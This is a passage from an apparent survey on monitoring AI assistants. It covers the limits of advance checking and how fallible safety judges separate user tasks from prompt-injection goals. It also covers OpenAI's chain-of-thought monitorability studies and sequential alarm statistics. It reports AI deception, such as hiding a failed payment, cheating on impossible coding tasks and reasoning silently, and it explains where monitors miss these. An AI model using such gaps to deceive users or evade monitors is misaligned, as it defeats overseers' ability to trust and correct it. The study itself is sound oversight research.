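A monitor that watches the script run has a much easier task. If the rule names a set of harmful actions, the monitor only has to check whether the next action is in that set. It does nothing while the script is running p, and it blocks the deletion if the script reaches it, so it never has to determine in advance whether p halts. The monitor is exact only if it sees every action and can stop each one.

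| What the rule forbids | Checking the script's text in advance | Checking each action |
|---|---|---|
| Ever deleting an email | Undecidable | Exact |
| Deleting an email within the first 100 steps | Decidable, by running the script for 100 steps | Exact |
| Ever sending a text with a banned phrase | Undecidable | Exact |
| Sending someone a program that would delete their emails | Undecidable | Undecidable |

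In the last row, the violation is delivering a string, so the monitor must predict what the string would do before anyone runs it. A second monitor on the recipient's computer could stop the deletion itself, which is again a named action. Amer and colleagues conclude that controlling an agent's actions where they take effect is better than judging the text that requests them.

Waiting for the forbidden action can be too late if an earlier step has already made the damage unavoidable. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to a program and cannot take it back. When the program signals that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another program. The service should accept the signal only if the first program will never use the resource again, but whether it will is undecidable. Detecting a later use is easy, but by then two programs may be using the resource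 at once.

Limits on length or running time can make an exact guard possible. If outputs have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, and a table could in principle list the forbidden ones. However, for an undecidable policy, no single program can produce the correct table for every maximum length. A guard can also classify scripts exactly if it can calculate from each script's text a limit on how many steps the script will take, because it can then run the script until it halts.

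### No finite rulebook certifies every safe program

A guard that can't classify every script might still approve those that come with proof of their safety. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies the limits of this approach. A rulebook is a finite set of rules in which every verdict has a certificate, evidence that a program can check in finite time. For example, a certificate that a script performs a forbidden action could be the number of steps after which it does so. There is no limit on how long the search for a certificate may take.

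Rulebooks of this kind cover exactly the semi-decidable sets. The set of safe programs is not semi-decidable, because confirming that the email-deleting script is safe means confirming that p never halts. So any rulebook that certifies only safe programs fails to certify some safe programs.

Pérez-Acle also asks whether a second rulebook could cover all the programs that break a requirement. The answer depends on the requirement.

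| Requirement | Can a rulebook cover every program that breaks it? | Can a rulebook cover every program that meets it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every input | No | No |

The second requirement concerns only the content of the output, not its timing. Some leaks have no certificate. Suppose a program publishes "0" immediately if it receives the first secret, but if it receives the second, it runs another program p and publishes "0" only if p halts. The outputs differ exactly when p never halts. If every such leak had a certificate, we could confirm that p never halts whenever that is true, which is impossible to do for every program.

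More generally, a rulebook can cover a category of programs defined by visible behaviour only if a finite record of behaviour is enough to show that a program belongs to it, and if some program can list all such records. For example, one observed call is enough to show that a program "calls the audit tool when given input 0", but no finite record is enough to show that a program "never deletes an email", because it may still delete one later.

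The omitted safe programs need not be much longer than the rulebook. Pérez-Acle constructs one that searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. Certifying this program would make it unsafe, so a rulebook that certifies only safe programs never certifies it. The program therefore searches forever and never performs the forbidden action. Its length is that of the rulebook's certificate checker plus a constant. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and each program was fewer than 950 characters longer than its checker.

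A time limit makes the question decidable, but answering it can still take a long time. A checker can find out whether a program performs a forbidden action within T steps by running it for T steps. Pérez-Acle proves that on computers that simulate programs efficiently, any checker that is always right must take roughly that long on some program. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker answers early enough for the program to act within the limit, the answer is wrong. In the worst case, an exact advance check is therefore about as slow as running the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no harm.

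Many individual programs are still easy to certify. For example, a program that contains no delete command and cannot create or call one will never delete anything. Operating systems use this approach for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the kernel. Its verifier admits only programs that it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones. Certifying other programs is as hard as solving an arbitrary problem in mathematics. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying it would prove the conjecture.

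### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

The theorem of Amer and colleagues concerns errors over infinitely many strings and gives no lower bound on the average error rate in use. They prove that this rate can be arbitrarily low for any fixed probability distribution over outputs, even if the policy is undecidable. For every δ above zero, some finite list of outputs has a total probability above 1 − δ. A guard that passes only the permitted outputs on this list never lets a forbidden output through, and it blocks a permitted one with probability below δ. The proof shows that this guard exists but gives no general way to build it, because building it requires knowing which outputs on the list are permitted.

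Simulations by Pérez-Acle suggest that hard cases are rare among programs not designed to be hard. Out of 2.2 million random programs with 4 to 24 instructions, about 1.6% were unsafe. A test that ran each program for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions. With 32 steps it missed 0.2% of them, and with 128 steps it missed no unsafe program of any length. These figures exclude programs that Pérez-Acle could not classify as safe or unsafe. The rates do not carry over to agents, because the code an agent writes differs from random instructions.

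Attackers can make rare errors common by searching for outputs that the guard misjudges. Suppose one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker, who gets a forbidden output past the guard 20% of the time and causes a loss of at least $10,000 with each success. The expected loss is at least 0.001 × 0.2 × $10,000 = $2 per use, however low the guard's error rate is on ordinary outputs. Amer and colleagues point out that this calculation also applies to decidable policies if the guard enforcing them is imperfect.

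### Can a rule ever fire?

An operator may also want to check the rules themselves. A mistake can mean that a rule can never fire, whatever the assistant does, and the lack of alarms is then falsely reassuring. To find such mistakes automatically, a program would have to decide whether any sequence of events can trigger the rule.

Ray proves that no program can decide whether a prefix is bad for every rule set in a language with two counters, if the rules can raise the counters, lower them and test whether they are zero. The proof uses Minsky machines, which have only two counters but can simulate any program. One can translate such a machine into a rule set in which each "tick" event carries out one instruction and a rule can fire if and only if the machine halts.

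Applying this rule during a run is easy, since the monitor carries out one instruction per tick. Only the question about all possible runs is undecidable. Ray's construction includes an event called "safe", which ends the calculation and makes the rest of the run acceptable. Without it, "tick" would be the only event, and if the machine eventually halted, every run would break the rule. The empty prefix would then already be bad, and recognising this would require solving the halting problem. So even if a rule is easy to apply at every step, there may be no program that always outputs "violated" at the earliest justified moment. A monitor that waits until the rule is broken still catches every violation, but later.

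Ray also identifies a more restricted language in which a program can always decide whether a rule can fire, using memory polynomial in the size of the rule set. Its main restrictions are:

- Counters never go down.
- A test compares one counter, or one counter plus the amount in the current action, with a fixed number.
- If each recipient has a separate counter, only actions that name the recipient can read or change it.

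The ban on comparing counters with each other is essential because, without it, two counters that only go up could act as one that also goes down. That counter's value would be the difference between the two, so it would be zero when they were equal.

The restricted language covers spending caps, quotas, rate limits and the rule against sending anything after the user revokes access. It covers only part of the rule about personal data, because a fallible judge has to supply the label.

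Suppose the transfer cap is €500 per recipient per day. Ray's monitor keeps a separate counter for each combination of recipient and day. A transfer of €300 to Ana on Monday raises her Monday counter to 300, and a transfer of €150 to Ben leaves it unchanged. If the assistant then tries to send Ana another €250 on Monday, the total would be €550, so the rule fires. On Tuesday the same transfer would start a new counter at 250. Because each day has new counters, no counter has to go down.

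There is no limit on the number of recipients, days or possible amounts, so a program cannot try every run to find out whether the rule can fire. Two simplifications reduce the search to a finite one without changing the answer:

1. All values above the cap have the same effect, so the program replaces each of them with 501. A counter then has only 502 possible values, from 0 to 501.
2. The first violation involves only one recipient on one day. Removing all other transfers from the run leaves a shorter run that still triggers the rule, so the program needs to examine only one counter.

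The search immediately finds that a single transfer of €501 triggers the rule. Now suppose the operator adds a step in which the assistant asks the user for confirmation. If a transfer would bring the total above €400, the monitor switches to a state called "user asked" for that recipient and day and stops checking the cap for them. The operator mistakenly places this test before the cap test. Any transfer that would bring the total above €500 would also bring it above €400, so it changes the state instead of triggering the cap rule. The program searches the totals from 0 to 400 and the "user asked" state, finds no violation, and reports that the rule can never fire.

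The search can still take a long time. A cap of €1 million, counted in cents, fits in 27 bits, but the counter has about 100 million possible values. The program saves memory by examining one combination of values at a time instead of storing them all.

The restricted language excludes a cap on net transfers because refunds lower its counter. The rule may still be possible to analyse, since Ray's proof needs two such counters and tests for zero. An operator can stay within the restricted language by capping outgoing transfers and ignoring refunds, but the monitor will then flag some transfers that the net cap would allow.

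## What if the monitor sees only part of the behaviour or must judge its meaning?

A monitor can apply the transfer cap with simple arithmetic if it sees every transfer with the correct amount. Many monitors see less. A log may omit the text of emails, or a faulty connection may drop events. Even a complete log is not enough for some requirements, because compliance depends on what a text means or why the assistant wrote it.

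### Runs that look alike

Suppose the assistant emails Ana a lunch invitation in one run and a customer's medical record in another. Only the second run breaks the rule on personal data, but the log entry is "email sent to Ana" in both. A monitor that observes only this entry gives both runs the same verdict, so any definite verdict is wrong for one of them. Choosing the verdict at random doesn't help, because the chance of an alarm is still the same in both runs. If that chance is 30%, the false-alarm rate is 30% and the miss rate is 70%. The two rates always add up to 100% because the total variation distance between the distributions of what the monitor observes in the two cases is zero.

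A hidden event may still have visible consequences. Bollig compares four systems that repeat a routine event and may have one error. The monitor knows how each system works but can't see the error.

| What the monitor sees if there is an error | Can it detect the error? |
|---|---|
| Only routine events, as in a run without an error | Never |
| One more routine event after the error, then "recovery" at every step | Yes, two steps after the error |
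| Any finite number of routine events after the error, then "recovery" at every step | Yes, but with no fixed limit on the delay |
| A blank step at the moment of the error, then routine events | Yes, at once |

A system is diagnosable for an error if the monitor eventually knows about every occurrence of it. The monitor knows a statement if it is true in every run that produces the same observations. The formula for diagnosability is G(error → F K P error), where K means "the monitor knows that" and P means "now or at some earlier point". Of the four systems in the table, only the first is not diagnosable.

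The dual requirement is opacity, which holds if an observer can never know that a secret event has occurred. The first system is opaque, which is bad for detecting errors but good for protecting a secret. An operator who deletes email bodies from the log to protect users' privacy faces the same conflict, because the monitor can no longer check the rule on personal data. The operator could label each email before deleting its body, but the monitor would then depend on the accuracy of the labels.

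### Monitorability relative to an observer

Bollig defines monitorability for a particular system and a particular observer. A property is monitorable if every sequence of observations the system can produce has a finite continuation, also possible for that system, from which the observer could tell whether the property holds. This becomes the classical definition if the observer sees every event and the system can produce any sequence of events.

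In one of Bollig's examples, a system idles for a while, and then either an invisible error occurs and the system shows "recovery" from then on, or no error ever occurs and it shows "success" from then on. The property to monitor is that an error eventually occurs. An observer who treats the system as a black box can never reach a verdict, because any sequence of visible events is possible with or without an invisible error. But an observer who knows how the system works can output "satisfied" at the first "recovery" and "violated" at the first "success". Either signal can follow any period of idling, so the property is monitorable for this observer.

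A program can decide whether a property is monitorable in this sense if a finite automaton describes the system and a formula of temporal logic describes the property:

1. Build an automaton that accepts exactly the observation sequences that the system can produce.
2. Build a second automaton that accepts a sequence if the observer then knows that the property holds. To do this, it tracks every situation the system could be in, given the observations.
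3. Build a third automaton in the same way for knowing that the property fails.
4. Run all three side by side, which gives a finite graph.
5. Check whether every point that the system can reach in this graph has a path, using only possible observations, to a point where the second or third automaton accepts. The property is monitorable exactly when this is true.

The second and third automata together also serve as the monitor. Clocks make the problem much harder, and Bollig warns that combining time with statements about knowledge quickly leads to undecidable questions.

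Learning more about the system rules out some of the runs that could explain a given sequence of observations, so it can add definite verdicts but never remove them. It can still make a property unmonitorable. In the earlier "meltdown" example, only a meltdown could settle the verdict. If the observer learns that the assistant never melts down, the property stops being monitorable, although the monitor's output on real runs stays the same.

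### Lost, swapped and corrupted events

The monitor may also receive a faulty copy of the events. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) mentions that messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order. Its logic covers four kinds of noise, in which an event disappears, swaps places with its neighbour, turns into a different event, or appears twice. A definite verdict is justified only if it is correct for every original sequence that the noise could have turned into the received one.

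For counting, they calculate exactly how much the noise reduces certainty. If up to l events may be corrupted, the monitor must see k + l occurrences of an event before it can conclude that at least k took place. It can conclude that fewer than k + l took place only if it sees fewer than k. Suppose the assistant may make at most three payments in a run, the run has ended, and up to two log entries may be corrupted. The monitor can conclude that the assistant broke the limit if it sees at least six payments, and that the assistant kept to it if it sees at most one. If it sees two to five, it can't conclude either.

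| Payments in the log | Verdict if the log is reliable | Verdict with up to two corrupted entries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| 2 or 3 | Satisfied | Undecided |
| 4 or 5 | Violated | Undecided |
| 6 or more | Violated | Violated |

If the log contains five payments, two may be corrupted versions of other events, leaving three real ones. If it contains two, corruption may have hidden two more. Ferguson and colleagues prove that no monitor can narrow the undecided range between these thresholds without risking a wrong verdict.

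Other kinds of noise affect only some rules. If one pair of neighbouring events may have swapped places, the monitor can't conclude from the log "revoke, send" that the assistant sent an email after the user revoked access, because the email may have come first. It can still conclude this from "revoke, read, send", since a single swap can't move the email ahead of the revocation. If events may be lost, a deletion that appears in the log still happened, but a payment may appear to have missed its deadline because its confirmation was lost.

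A property is immune to a kind of noise if that noise never changes the verdict on any prefix. The revocation rule is immune to repeated events because logging the same email or revocation twice makes no difference, but the transfer cap isn't, because one transfer of €300 logged twice looks like €600. A property can be immune and still be useless to monitor. "The assistant checks its inbox infinitely often" is immune to all four kinds of noise because its verdict is "undecided" whatever the monitor receives.

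A second copy of the events can restore some of the lost certainty, even if it is also noisy. Suppose one channel may swap a single pair of neighbouring events and another may corrupt a single event. Both report "read, pay, confirm". If the first channel had swapped two of these three events, the true sequence would differ from the report in two places, but the second channel can change only one. The first two events must therefore be "read" and "pay". The third remains uncertain, because the first channel may have swapped it with a fourth event and the second may have corrupted it.

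### The best possible trade-off for a fallible judge

The judge that checks emails for personal data can also make mistakes, and there is usually no known limit on how many. Ray asks how good a decision can be when it rests on fallible information. In this analysis, a gate decides whether to block a single proposed action before it happens. A false block is a false alarm that stops an acceptable action.

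Let I be the information available to the gate, such as the judge's score. For each miss rate β, Ray defines roc_I(β) as the lowest false-block rate that a rule using only I can achieve while missing at most a share β of violations. These values form a frontier, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics describes the rules that reach it. They block the observations with the highest likelihood ratios first and, if necessary, decide at random whether to block those at the threshold.

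Suppose a judge gives each email one of three scores.

| Score | Share of emails with personal data | Share of harmless emails | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 2% | 30 |
| Medium | 30% | 18% | 1.7 |
| Low | 10% | 80% | 0.125 |

Blocking only the high scores gives a miss rate of 40% and a false-block rate of 2%. To reduce the miss rate to 20%, the gate must catch another 20% of the violations. Catching each additional 1% of violations means blocking another 18/30 = 0.6% of harmless emails among medium scores, or 80/10 = 8% among low scores. The rule that blocks the fewest harmless emails therefore blocks all the high-scoring emails and a random two-thirds of the medium-scoring ones. Its false-block rate is 2% + 12% = 14%, so roc_I(0.2) = 14%. Blocking all medium and high scores gives a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 20%, and reducing the miss rate to zero requires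 blocking every email.

A wrapper is software that processes the judge's output before the gate decides, for example by rescaling the score or combining several rules. A wrapper with no other information about the email can only assign a probability of blocking to each of the three scores. The calculation above covers every such assignment, so no such wrapper can improve on its result.

New information can lower the frontier. Suppose the gate also has a record of whether the assistant opened the customer database earlier in the run. Medium-scoring emails that followed a database visit account for 27% of all violations and 3% of all harmless emails. Medium-scoring emails that did not follow a visit account for 3% of violations and 15% of harmless emails. The gate can catch the additional 20% of violations by blocking some of the medium-scoring emails that followed a visit, which also blocks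 about 2.2% of harmless emails. The false-block rate at a 20% miss rate falls from 14% to about 4%. Some information makes no difference, but extra information never raises the frontier, because the gate doesn't have to use it.

A second judge's score may add information if I is only the first judge's score. If I is the full text of the email, the frontier for that text already limits any judge that reads only the text, and any combination of such judges. The frontier assumes fixed probabilities, so it shifts if people start writing different kinds of emails.

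### Tests of 23 judges

Ray tested how well 23 judges, including general language models and dedicated safety classifiers, separate users' requests from attackers' instructions. Each judge scored the same 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals from AgentDojo. Ray measured separation by AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen attacker goal scores higher than a randomly chosen user task, with ties counted as half. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

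Larger models did not consistently score higher, and the sample was too small to rank most of the judges. Google's Gemma-2-9B had an AUC of 0.813 (95% confidence interval 0.718 to 0.908), and no other judge was significantly better after correction for multiple comparisons.

The test used bare instructions, without the surrounding conversation or tool calls, and the correct label depended on where each instruction came from. Several low-scoring attacker goals contained no sign of their origin. For instance, a request to send a payment may be legitimate from the user but an attack from a stranger's email. Some of the errors may therefore reflect missing information, though Ray's data don't establish the cause.

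AUC also averages over all thresholds, whereas a deployed gate uses one. Three judges with AUCs of about 0.81 had visibly different curves at low false-alarm rates, where a usable gate has to operate. Performance also depends on the kind of violation. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier from Meta, caught 85% of violations in a set Ray compiled, with 9% false blocks, but only 54% in the AgentDojo texts, with 10% false blocks.

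### Do judges notice who authorised an action?

A second experiment gave the judges the missing context. Ray took the final tool call from each of 123 AgentDojo tasks and built two versions of the situation around it, one where the instruction for the call came from the user and one where it came from untrusted tool output. The call and the wording of the instruction were identical in both, so a judge that looked only at the action could not tell them apart.

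The measure was the share of pairs in which the judge gave the unauthorised version the higher risk score, again counting ties as half.

| Judge's size | Unauthorised version scored higher | Tie | Authorised version scored higher | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0 | 123 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 3 billion | 15 | 108 | 0 | 0.561 |
| 7 billion | 116 | 6 | 1 | 0.967 |

The 3-billion-parameter model usually gave both versions the same score, but whenever the scores differed, they were in the right order. The 7-billion-parameter model almost always scored them in the right order. Its result of 0.967 doesn't mean that it would catch 97% of unauthorised actions, because any difference in the right direction counts as a success. Scores of 0.41 and 0.40 would count even if no sensible threshold lies between them. The test also varied only the source, while in real runs many other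 things vary too. For the same reasons, 0.967 is not comparable with the AUCs in the first experiment.

### Intentions and written reasoning

The ninth requirement, that the assistant does not intend to deceive, raises the problem of look-alike runs again. Suppose the assistant tells the user that it has paid all the invoices, although one payment failed. It may have overlooked the failure or hidden it. The tool calls and messages can be identical in both cases, and then no monitor that sees only these events can distinguish the two.

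A monitor can also observe the intermediate steps that reasoning models write out before acting or answering, known as a chain of thought. If the assistant writes "the payment failed, but I'll say it went through", that is strong evidence of deception. An operator could replace the ninth requirement with "the assistant never writes down a plan to mislead the user". This is a safety property, with a judge deciding which passages count as such a plan. It is only a substitute for the original requirement, because an assistant could deceive the user without writing down a plan.

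Researchers who study this kind of text use the word "monitorability" in a different sense. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines it as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. This ability is a matter of degree, which researchers estimate from experiments, and it doesn't require verdicts that are certain or permanent. It depends on the monitor as well as the agent, since reasoning written in French may contain everything relevant and still be useless to a monitor that can't read French.

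### How OpenAI measures it

To test a monitor, researchers need to know the right answer, which is difficult when the monitor must judge what influenced a model. Guan and colleagues use three kinds of test.

- **Intervention tests** change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint that the answer is D, and compare the model's behaviour with and without the change. The monitor has to say whether the hint influenced the answer.
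- **Process tests** use mathematics and physics problems with only a few known routes to the solution. If the model's answer is correct, the monitor has to find one of these routes in what the model wrote.
- **Outcome tests** use situations in which the result reveals what happened. For example, if a programming task is impossible but the model's code passes all the tests, the model must have cheated.

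An intervention test can measure how much a hint changes the frequency of an answer, but not whether the hint caused a particular answer. Suppose the model chooses D in 25% of runs without the hint and in 85% with it. The hint then caused at least 60/85, or about 71%, of the D answers in the runs with the hint. A monitor gets the full detection score if it reports an influence in at least 71% of those answers, and a proportionally lower score if it reports fewer.

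The overall score is (1 − miss rate) × (1 − false-alarm rate), which is the share of positive cases that the monitor detects times the share of negative cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that decides by tossing a fair coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that always raises an alarm scores zero. For process tests, the second factor is fixed at 1, because a wrong answer doesn't show that the model failed to use a valid route.

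This score doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is, so it can be used to compare models that misbehave at different rates. But as with the Claude Code checker, most alarms can be false if violations are rare, even when the score is high.

### What the reasoning text adds

Guan and colleagues gave monitors only a model's actions and final answers, only its reasoning, or everything. In most of the experiments the monitor was OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking. Monitors that saw only the reasoning did much better than those that saw only the actions and answers, and those that saw everything generally did best. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned at greater length could match a larger one's ability and be easier to monitor, though it used more computing power overall. Asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the reasoning behind the replies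 also helped.

These results fit Ray's frontier, since the reasoning gives the monitor extra information. But the frontier describes the best possible use of that information, and a real monitor can do worse after reading more. In a small number of cases during training, text in the model's final response misled OpenAI's monitors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a study by Algaba and colleagues in which the benefit of seeing reasoning depended substantially on how strong the reader was and whether it could see the prompt.

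The test closest to the unpaid invoice example gave models tasks they could not complete because a tool or essential information was missing. A model misbehaved if it claimed success or did not admit the failure. The researchers found some misbehaviour that the monitor could not detect from the model's reasoning. They suggest that such a lie is simple enough for the model to tell without first working it out in writing. In the other outcome tests, the few misses they found appeared to come from wrong labels.

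OpenAI also checked whether its tests would detect a loss of monitorability. It trained one model to write reasoning that was less revealing in general, and the model's overall score dropped clearly. Another model learned to avoid three topics, and its score fell in only one of 13 evaluations, so a small set of tests can miss a narrow change.

### Why the text may not be faithful

A language model's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects the process that led to the model's action. It may not be faithful, because the text does not record all of the model's internal computation. For example, a model might follow a hint and then write a justification that never mentions it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, lists unfaithful reasoning as a key limitation of monitoring a model's reasoning.

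Guan and colleagues argue that, for most practical purposes, a model's reasoning doesn't need to be faithful as long as a monitor can use the text to predict the behaviour that matters. For example, a model's account of how it found a security flaw may be inaccurate, but a monitor can still use it to predict that the model is about to exploit the flaw. Conversely, a particular monitor may be unable to read reasoning that is faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that each of these properties needs its own evidence.

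For the ninth requirement, however, a monitor must judge the assistant's intention as well as predict its behaviour. The monitor may correctly predict that the assistant will give the user false information, but whether this counts as deception depends on why the assistant does so. If the assistant's written reason is not its real one, the monitor can misjudge the intention even when its prediction is correct.

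Many outside monitors don't have access to the full reasoning. According to *Beyond Training*, OpenAI gives users of its reasoning models only summaries, as a safety measure. Google displays the full text in one of its consoles but doesn't provide it to programs that call its models. A company building its own monitor for an assistant may therefore have less information than the developer of the underlying model.

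### The measurements in late 2026

The early results were fairly encouraging. Guan and colleagues tracked two large reinforcement learning runs, for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, in which the models were rewarded for successful attempts. Monitorability rose at first and then stayed mostly steady, apart from a notable dip midway through the second run. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning. OpenAI found this reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily keep information out of it.

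OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" (quoted in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, 2026). Astra could also do many more tasks without any written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers monitorability separately for ordinary and adversarial conditions and includes an external evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist and co-authors had asked developers to report this kind of change in a 2025 paper.

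*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a November study from OpenAI (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Models that predicted text better before any further training also reasoned better without writing, and some changes in architecture improved this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could increase control over the written reasoning. Both measures are imperfect substitutes for monitorability, but the researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

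The finding about reinforcement learning doesn't directly contradict the earlier one, because the first study measured how well a monitor could predict behaviour under ordinary conditions, while the second measured an ability that a model may not use. Models' growing ability to reason without writing is a more immediate problem for the ninth requirement. If the assistant can decide to hide a failed payment without writing anything about it, its written reasoning may look the same as it would after an honest mistake.

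## How can an alarm during a run have a bounded error rate?

Suppose an operator wants at most 5% of the assistant's successful runs to trigger an alarm. Setting a judge's threshold to flag 5% of acceptable actions doesn't achieve this, because each action in a 20-action run can trigger an alarm. The 5% limit has to apply to the whole run, regardless of how long it lasts or when the alarm comes.

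### Why repeated checks inflate false alarms

If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a successful run with n checks has a 1 − 0.95ⁿ chance of at least one false alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives this chance as 22.6% for 5 checks, 40.1% for 10 and 64.2% for 20. If the checks depend on each other, the chance can be anywhere from 5% to n times 5%, capped at 100%.

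Testing all the evidence so far, instead of each action alone, slows the growth in the chance of a false alarm but doesn't stop it. Suppose a monitor repeats an ordinary significance test at the 5% level each time a new batch of data arrives. Successive tests share most of their data, so their results are similar, and the chance of a false alarm rises only to about 14% after five tests and 25% after 20. On an endless run, however, a false alarm is eventually certain. Such tests use a p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if nothing is wrong. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains that p-values rely on a sample size fixed in advance, and that looking early breaks this assumption.

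A simple correction is to divide the limit by the number of checks. With 20 checks, each one gets a limit of 0.25%, and the total cannot exceed 5%. But the operator has to know the maximum number of checks in advance, which is impossible for an always-on assistant. The stricter threshold also misses more failures.

### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s, Abraham Wald developed a test for observations that arrive one at a time. His sequential probability ratio test updates the likelihood ratio of "faulty" to "healthy" after each observation. For a false-alarm limit α and a miss limit β, it works as follows:

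- If the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, the test raises an alarm.
- If the ratio falls to β/(1 − α), the test declares the system healthy.
- Otherwise it waits for the next observation.

Every sequence that ends at the upper threshold A is at least A times as probable for a faulty system as for a healthy one. The chance of an alarm on a faulty system is therefore at least A times the false-alarm rate. Setting the first to 1 − β and the second to α gives A = (1 − β)/α. The actual error rates can differ slightly from these limits because the ratio usually jumps past a threshold.

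In the earlier example, tool B makes up 10% of a healthy assistant's calls and 40% of a faulty one's. With limits of 1% on false alarms and 5% on misses, the thresholds are 95 and about 0.05. A fixed-length test needs 30 calls to meet both limits, while Wald's test needs about half as many on average. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that, for independent observations, no test with the same error rates needs fewer on average. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies Wald's test to repeated runs of an agent to check whether the agent's pass rate has dropped from 90% to 80%. The test again saves about half of the 109 runs that a fixed-length test needs.

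The lower threshold is a problem when a system can go wrong after the test has cleared it. For example, the test might clear an assistant after 15 normal calls, just before the assistant reads a malicious email. Kiefer and Sistla's likelihood-ratio monitor avoids this by keeping only the upper threshold, so it doesn't stop monitoring a run that has looked healthy so far.

### E-processes and Ville's inequality

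The likelihood ratio is one example of an e-process, which *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) defines as a running quantity that is never negative and whose expected value under the tested hypothesis is at most 1, no matter when one stops. The decision to stop may depend on everything observed so far, but not on future observations.

An e-process is like a gambler's money. The gambler starts with €1 and bets against the hypothesis "this run is healthy", at odds that are fair if the hypothesis is true. On a healthy run, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large gain is evidence that the run is not healthy. If the expected amount after the next bet always equals the current amount on a healthy run, the process is a test martingale.

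The likelihood ratio meets this condition. Given the events so far, suppose the next event x has probability p(x) in a healthy run and q(x) in a faulty one. The event multiplies the ratio by q(x)/p(x). In a healthy run, the expected value of this factor is the sum of p(x) × q(x)/p(x) over all possible events, which is the sum of q(x), or 1.

Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, states that under the tested hypothesis, the chance that an e-process ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The proof is short:

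1. Choose any number of steps n. Stop when the process first reaches 1/α, or at step n if it hasn't done so by then.
2. The expected value at that moment is at most 1, by the definition of an e-process.
3. Runs that reached 1/α contribute at least 1/α times their probability to this expected value, and the other runs contribute at least zero.
4. The probability of reaching 1/α within n steps is therefore at most α.
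5. This holds for every n, so it also holds for an endless run.

Suppose each call has a 10% chance of being suspicious in a successful run and a 30% chance in a failing run, regardless of earlier calls. A suspicious call multiplies the ratio by 3, and any other call multiplies it by 0.7/0.9 = 7/9. With a 5% limit on false alarms, the threshold is 1/0.05 = 20. Three suspicious calls in a row raise the ratio from 1 to 3, then 9, then 27, which triggers an alarm. If one ordinary call comes before the third suspicious one, the ratio still reaches 21, but with two ordinary calls it reaches only about 16, which is too low to trigger an alarm.

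This monitor is slow to raise an alarm when a run goes wrong late. After 100 ordinary calls, the ratio is so low that an alarm takes 26 suspicious calls in a row. The designer can speed this up by averaging several e-processes, which gives another e-process even if they depend on each other. For example, the monitor can divide its initial stake of 1 into 200 equal parts and start betting with one more part at each of the first 200 calls. After 100 ordinary calls, an alarm then takes seven suspicious calls in a row. The false-alarm limit is still 5%, but when a run fails from the start, an alarm takes eight suspicious calls instead of three.

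A designer can also vary the threshold over time. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor with a setting a that makes early alarms harder to trigger. In an episode of K steps, the chance of a false alarm by step t is at most α × a^−(K−t). With α = 5%, K = 100 and a = 1.01, this upper bound is about 3% at the halfway point and 5% at the end. The monitor was tested on a robot-control model, among other systems.

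The likelihood ratio needs a description of failing runs, but some e-processes do not. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans, 2026) applies one to software that follows an object through a video. The hypothesis is that the expected quality of the tracking, on a scale from 0 to 1, never falls below a level ε. Each quality score M multiplies the evidence by 1 + λ(ε − M), where the betting rate λ depends only on earlier scores. If the hypothesis is true, the expected factor is at most 1. For example, with ε = 0.5 and λ = 1, a score of 0.9 multiplies the evidence by 0.6 and a score of 0.2 multiplies it by 1.3, so 12 scores of 0.2 in a row trigger an alarm at the 5% limit. An assistant's monitor could use a judge's scores in the same way to detect that they had become too low on average, though this would not necessarily mean that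 the run will fail.

### Learning the evidence from past runs

Nobody knows the exact probabilities of a language-model agent's behaviour, so *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) estimates the likelihood ratio from past runs. It works with any verifier, a judge that scores the run so far after each action. It treats the sequence of scores as drawn from one distribution if the final answer will be correct and another if it will be wrong. It then tests the hypothesis that the run will succeed.

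1. The operator collects past runs, scores them after every action, labels each as a success or a failure, and splits them at random into two halves.
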